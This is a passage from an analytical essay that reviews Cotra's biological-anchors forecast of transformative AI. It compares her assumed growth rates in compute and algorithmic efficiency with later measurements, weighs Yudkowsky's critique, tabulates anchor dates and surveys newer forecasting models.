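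What a model is trained on also matters. AlphaStar trained on one strategy game and could not have become a virtual office worker however much computation it used. A model trained on text, code and images from across the internet is a much better test of the lifetime estimate, and the first such runs to exceed it came later.

These newer runs allow a stronger version of the argument. Cotra stated her anchors in terms of 2020 algorithms, so Grok 4 should be compared with them in effective FLOP. If algorithms improved threefold a year for five years, each operation in 2025 was equivalent to about 240 in 2020, and Grok 4's training was equivalent to roughly 10²⁹ FLOP. That exceeds even the adjusted median of the lifetime anchor, 10²⁸. Under the lifetime hypothesis, such a run had at least an even chance of being enough, so its failure should cut the weight on that hypothesis by about half or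 more.

The same figure is a hundredth of Cotra's median for the short-horizon neural network anchor, and a far smaller fraction of the medians for the others. All of those anchors predict no transformative AI in 2026, so its absence gives no reason to prefer one over another.

### Whether the GPT design stopped improving

Yudkowsky's most testable claim was about GPT-3's design. He suspected that if developers scaled it up to the size Cotra calculated for a human-level model and trained it with 2021 techniques, it would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3 and behave "like GPT-4 would, but not much better". GPT-4 did not exist yet, so the phrase had no fixed meaning, but he seems to have expected about one more generation of progress.

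Models have improved by much more than that since, though nobody has run the experiment he described. Cotra's hypothetical model has 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, about 1,700 times GPT-3's 175 billion. Developers have also changed their methods. Many newer models activate only part of the network for each token, and developers put much more effort into post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. They also let models work through a problem at length before answering.

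GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, comes closer to a test because OpenAI mainly enlarged the first stage of training. Many people found the model disappointing. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Earlier GPT releases had each been about a hundred times larger than the one before. At that rate, GPT-5 would have used about 10²⁷ FLOP, but OpenAI used less than it had for GPT-4.5.

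This partly supports Yudkowsky, since scaling up one recipe had become a poor way to spend money compared with changing the recipe. But the saturation he described was a leveling off in the model's measured error, and the scaling laws have mostly held, according to Alexander's review. Epoch AI attributes OpenAI's choice largely to market pressure, because scaling up post-training would have taken more time. It expected the next flagship model to use more computation than GPT-4.5.

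Yudkowsky gave mixture-of-experts, which activates only part of a network, as an example of a possible change in method. He did not expect much from it, but said that even a change that small would make Cotra's calculation obsolete if it more than halved the required compute every two years. Developers adopted the technique widely. At a rate of threefold a year, all improvements in algorithms together cut the required compute ninefold in two years. By Yudkowsky's standard, Cotra's calculation therefore became obsolete without the larger change in method that he thought more likely.

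He also suggested a less bad way to use biological figures, for people who insisted on them. They could picture the computing requirement falling from evolution's total towards a single brain's as researchers learned more. He thought gradient descent had already lowered it by ten orders of magnitude. Threefold improvement each year for the six years since 2020 would lower it by almost three more. He was right about the direction but declined to estimate the speed, which is what Cotra turned out to have got wrong.

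### Why Cotra's date was too late

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes Cotra's late date mainly to one parameter. It relies on John Crox, who in 2025 compared the growth rates that Cotra and Tom Davidson had assumed with figures Epoch AI had since gathered. Davidson had extended Cotra's model in 2023 to account for AI speeding up its own development.

Both forecasters came close on how fast companies would increase their spending and how fast computing would become cheaper. Both ignored the fact that training runs were also getting longer. They expected algorithms to improve by about 30 per cent a year, when the actual figure was about 200 per cent. Altogether they had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, against an actual 10.7-fold. (By coincidence, 3.6 is also Epoch AI's figure for the growth of physical compute alone. For frontier language models, Epoch AI gives a higher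 rate, about fivefold a year since 2020.)

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her model. Her chief source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. The 2019 classifier needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, with a halving every two to three years, because nobody has built one and researchers can't aim at it as directly as they can at a benchmark.

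Her caution explains only part of the error. Using the study's own rate, a halving every 16 months or about 1.7-fold a year, would have closed less than a third of the gap between 1.3-fold and threefold on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from the choice of task. Matching AlexNet had become easy, and later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

Cotra also limited how much algorithms could improve, allowing about a thousandfold gain by 2100 for the medium-horizon anchor. If algorithms improved threefold a year, they would reach that limit by about 2026.

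*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also supports a rate near threefold, with an estimate of about 3.5-fold a year. But a single rate may be misleading, because many new methods help large models more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which mixture-of-experts saves about 10 per cent in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. If real methods behave like this, a factor measured at one scale may not hold at another, and the figure for Grok 4's training compute in 2020 FLOP could be too high or too low.

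Marius Hobbhahn had pointed out that Cotra treated growth rates as single values when they should have been ranges that could change over time. With ranges, the early 2030s would have looked much more likely in 2020. Her forecast gave dates as early as the current median less than a 10 per cent chance.

### Whether the anchors mattered

Alexander argues that the choice of anchor made little difference. The forecast spanned about twelve orders of magnitude of growth, and over that range a change in the growth rate matters more than a change in the target. He also found that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the estimate.

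A simple way to test the claim is to start from the 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3 in 2020, assume a constant growth rate, and calculate the year in which the largest training run would reach each anchor's median.

| Anchor | Median (FLOP) | Year at 3.6-fold growth | Year at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 2039 | 2030 |
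| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2052 | 2037 |

(Cotra's own dates are later, partly because of the limits she put on algorithms.)

For the medium-horizon anchor, the error in the growth rate moves the date by ten years. At the slower rate, choosing the long horizon over the short one moves it by 13 years, so in 2020 the choice of anchor mattered at least as much as the growth rate, which Alexander blames. At the faster rate, that choice moves the date by seven years, which is still a large difference to anyone deciding what to do before 2030.

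The anchors cancel out in the average because Cotra gave 35 per cent of the weight to the three anchors below the medium horizon and 35 per cent to everything above it. Removing both sides therefore leaves the middle about where it was. The cancellation reflects her judgement, and would have happened even if all six figures had been wrong.

Alexander also uses METR's results to rule out the short-horizon anchor, arguing that models can already do tasks that take people seconds but are not yet human-level. This confuses two meanings of "horizon". METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, whereas Cotra meant the length of experience a model needs in training before it gets feedback. Models that learned mostly from predicting the next word can now do hours of work, which is, if anything, evidence that a model can learn to do long tasks largely from short-horizon feedback. No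 known training run has come near the short-horizon anchor's estimate of 10³¹ FLOP, in 2020 terms.

The record best supports Cotra's prediction that AI would improve steadily as effective compute grew, which she could have made without considering the brain. If Carlsmith's central figure for the brain were 100 times too low, the medium-horizon requirement would rise nearly ten-thousandfold, but at 10.7-fold annual growth the date would slip by only about four years. At that rate, any target between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ FLOP gives a date between 2028 and 2035, whether the target comes from counting synapses or from a guess. The brain did provide a reason to put the target in that range instead of at 10²⁵ or 10⁶⁰. That has some value, but we can't tell from the dates since 2020 whether the reason was a good one.

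### A corrected forecast that nobody can check yet

According to Alexander, Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model and got human-level AI in 2030. Alexander notes that this matches current opinion, but agreement with other people's forecasts is weak support for the model. The model would succeed if such AI arrived in about 2030, which hasn't happened yet.

Faster growth alone may not be enough to bring the forecast forward to 2030. An early 2025 update of Davidson's model started from a date of about 2040 for full automation of the economy. Epoch AI's growth rates moved that date only to late 2034. It reached about 2030 only after the update also replaced the brain-based compute requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP with one of 2 × 10³² FLOP (counted with 2022 algorithms). The lower figure came from an estimate that 2024 systems could already automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research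 tasks.

A model with this many adjustable inputs can also fit whatever its user already believes. Yudkowsky suspected this in 2021. He cited a rule, credited to Charles Platt, that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away, and noted that a 2020 report gave 2050. One forecaster recalls changing each parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet, when it was new, to a value that seemed more correct and getting a median of around 2030. A critic replied that if the same method gives 2030 or 2050 equally well, the intuition probably came first. The forecaster answered that working with the spreadsheet had changed their intuition.

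A reader made a similar complaint about Alexander's review, arguing that if Cotra had used the right rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep her forecast at a respectable date. Alexander doubted it. He thought Hernandez and Brown's study was the only one of its kind she could have used, and that her other inputs were about right.

Alexander's review is fairly favorable to Yudkowsky too. Alexander reads him as saying that AI would arrive before the 2050s, either because deep learning would succeed sooner than Cotra thought or because someone would invent a better method, and judges that the first is happening. Such a prediction is hard to get wrong, since it covers both the success of existing methods and their replacement. But it did commit Yudkowsky to an earlier date than Cotra's, and most forecasters have since moved toward earlier dates, including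 Cotra, who changed her median to 2040 in 2022.

### What newer forecasts use instead

Davidson presented his 2023 report, published by Open Philanthropy, as an extension of Cotra's framework. It keeps her central assumption that some amount of computation would have been enough to train human-level AI with the algorithms of 2020. Davidson also used biology in a smaller way, taking the relation between animals' behaviour and their brain size as one of seven considerations in estimating how much more compute it takes to automate all tasks than to automate a few.

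Epoch AI built an alternative called the Direct Approach, which also compares available FLOP with required FLOP. It extrapolates a scaling law for language models to estimate how much compute would be enough for human-level work, so the estimate doesn't depend on how many operations a synapse performs. Epoch AI calls the results "illustrative and highly speculative guesses".

More recent models rely on METR's time horizons. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will far surpass the best people at almost all mental work. It uses the time horizon to estimate how much effective compute full automation of coding requires. The model puts that milestone three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because it predicts that AI will speed up research less in the meantime. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under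 Compute Slowdowns* also links the horizon to training compute, and uses OpenAI's own spending forecasts to 2030 to estimate how much a compute slowdown would delay progress.

Like Cotra, these forecasters ask when growing effective compute will reach a fixed requirement, but they estimate the requirement from the performance of existing AI systems. That was hardly possible in 2020, because GPT-3 could do so little sustained work that there was no trend in task length to extend. The newer method also has a weak step: deciding how long a task an AI must complete before it can do a whole job. The AI Futures team guessed that serious self-improvement would need a horizon of between a few weeks and a few months. Nobody has measured that threshold or the brain's FLOP/s.
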